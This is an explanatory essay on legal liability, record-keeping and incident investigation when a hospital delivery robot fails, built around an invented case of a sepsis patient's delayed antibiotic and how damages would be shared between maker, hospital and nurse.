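In the United States, a hospital that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, and a court can penalise it for failing to do so. Under the EU directive, a maker that can't produce its logs may face the presumption that its robot was defective. These rules give hospitals and makers a reason to keep records that could be used against them. Privacy law is a reason to keep less, because corridor video also shows patients unconnected to the case. The hospital should therefore restrict who can see the video and delete it when the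 case ends.

The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed in 2017 that robots should carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would continuously record the robot's sensor data and relevant internal states, with the time of each entry. Ordinary task logs often show only that a robot stopped, but with this record an investigator could also see what the robot had detected and which decision it made.

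A flight recorder is useful partly because independent investigators can read it and the airline can't edit it. A robot's recorder would need the same protection, because if only the supplier can open the file, the company with the most to lose controls the evidence. But even a perfect recorder wouldn't show that the nurse was looking after eight patients, or that the bag went missing after someone had taken it out of the drawer.

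Winfield, Jirotka and their colleagues have also worked on mock investigations, in which volunteers play witnesses to a staged robot accident and others try to find out what happened. In one scenario, an older woman has collapsed at home while her robot, which should have called for help, wanders around. The investigators have to combine the robot's data with interviews, much as air accident investigators do, to find the cause rather than decide whom to punish.

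A hospital could do this in an afternoon with a dummy medicine. The investigators might discover, without anyone being harmed, that the video is kept for only three days or that nobody can export the log. But volunteers in a staged accident don't fear losing their jobs, so real witnesses may be less forthcoming.

### A delivery that never reached the patient

In this invented case, the patient in bed 7 has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and needs an antibiotic at 10 pm. The pharmacy puts it in a supply robot. At 9:41 pm the robot stops on the ward and its system reports the delivery as complete. Nobody takes the antibiotic out, and the robot drives away with it. A pharmacist finds it in the robot's drawer at 3 am. The patient gets it at 3:20 am and goes to intensive care the next morning.

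Who is liable depends on what investigators find, and several of these findings could be true together:

| Finding | Points to | Best defence |
|---|---|---|
| After an update, the system reported "complete" as soon as the drawer unlocked | Maker | The manual explained this and told hospitals to scan each item |
| The hospital switched off arrival scans at night because nobody had time for the alerts | Hospital | Scanning was optional and other hospitals don't do it |
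| The nurse had no bag but signed that she had given the dose | Nurse, and the hospital as her employer | She confused two patients during an emergency |
| The nurse looked for the bag, phoned the pharmacy and heard that the robot had delivered it | Hospital, and perhaps the maker | The pharmacist relied on the only record available |

Courts consider instructions when deciding how safe a product should be, but makers must also allow for foreseeable mistakes. Busy staff will foreseeably take "complete" to mean that the medicine has arrived, which weakens the maker's defence. The hospital's defence is weaker still if the same thing happened twice last month and nobody changed the procedure. The nurse's liability depends almost entirely on whether she made a false record or believed one.

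Suppose a European court sets the damage at €1 million and assigns 60% of the blame to the maker, 30% to the hospital and 10% to the nurse. Under the directive, the patient can claim the full €1 million from the maker, even though others contributed to the harm. The maker can then try to recover up to €400,000 from the hospital under national law, since the hospital would normally cover its nurse's share.

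Some American states make each defendant pay only its own share of the damages. With the same shares and $1 million in damages, a patient in one of those states would have to collect $600,000 from the maker and $400,000 from the hospital. If the maker were a start-up that had gone bankrupt without insurance, she would lose the $600,000. In states that still hold defendants jointly liable, she could collect the full $1 million from the hospital.

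She could also lose completely. Suppose that out of 100 patients like her, 25 would need intensive care even with a prompt antibiotic, and 40 would need it after a five-hour delay. The delay then accounts for 15 of the 40, or 37.5%. A court that asks whether the delay more likely than not put her in intensive care would have to answer no, even if everyone agreed that the delivery had failed. Some American states allow compensation for the lost chance of a better outcome, but others don't. The EU's presumption for complicated cases might not help either, because she would still have to show that the delay was likely to have caused her harm.

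Her case might not appear in any public record of robot accidents. The robot is a machine, not a medical device, so medical device reporting rules don't apply in Europe or the United States. Once the AI requirements move into EU machinery law in 2028, the maker of a robot with high-risk AI may have to report an incident like this one. But that duty might not cover the incident if the fault lay in ordinary software that marks deliveries as complete.
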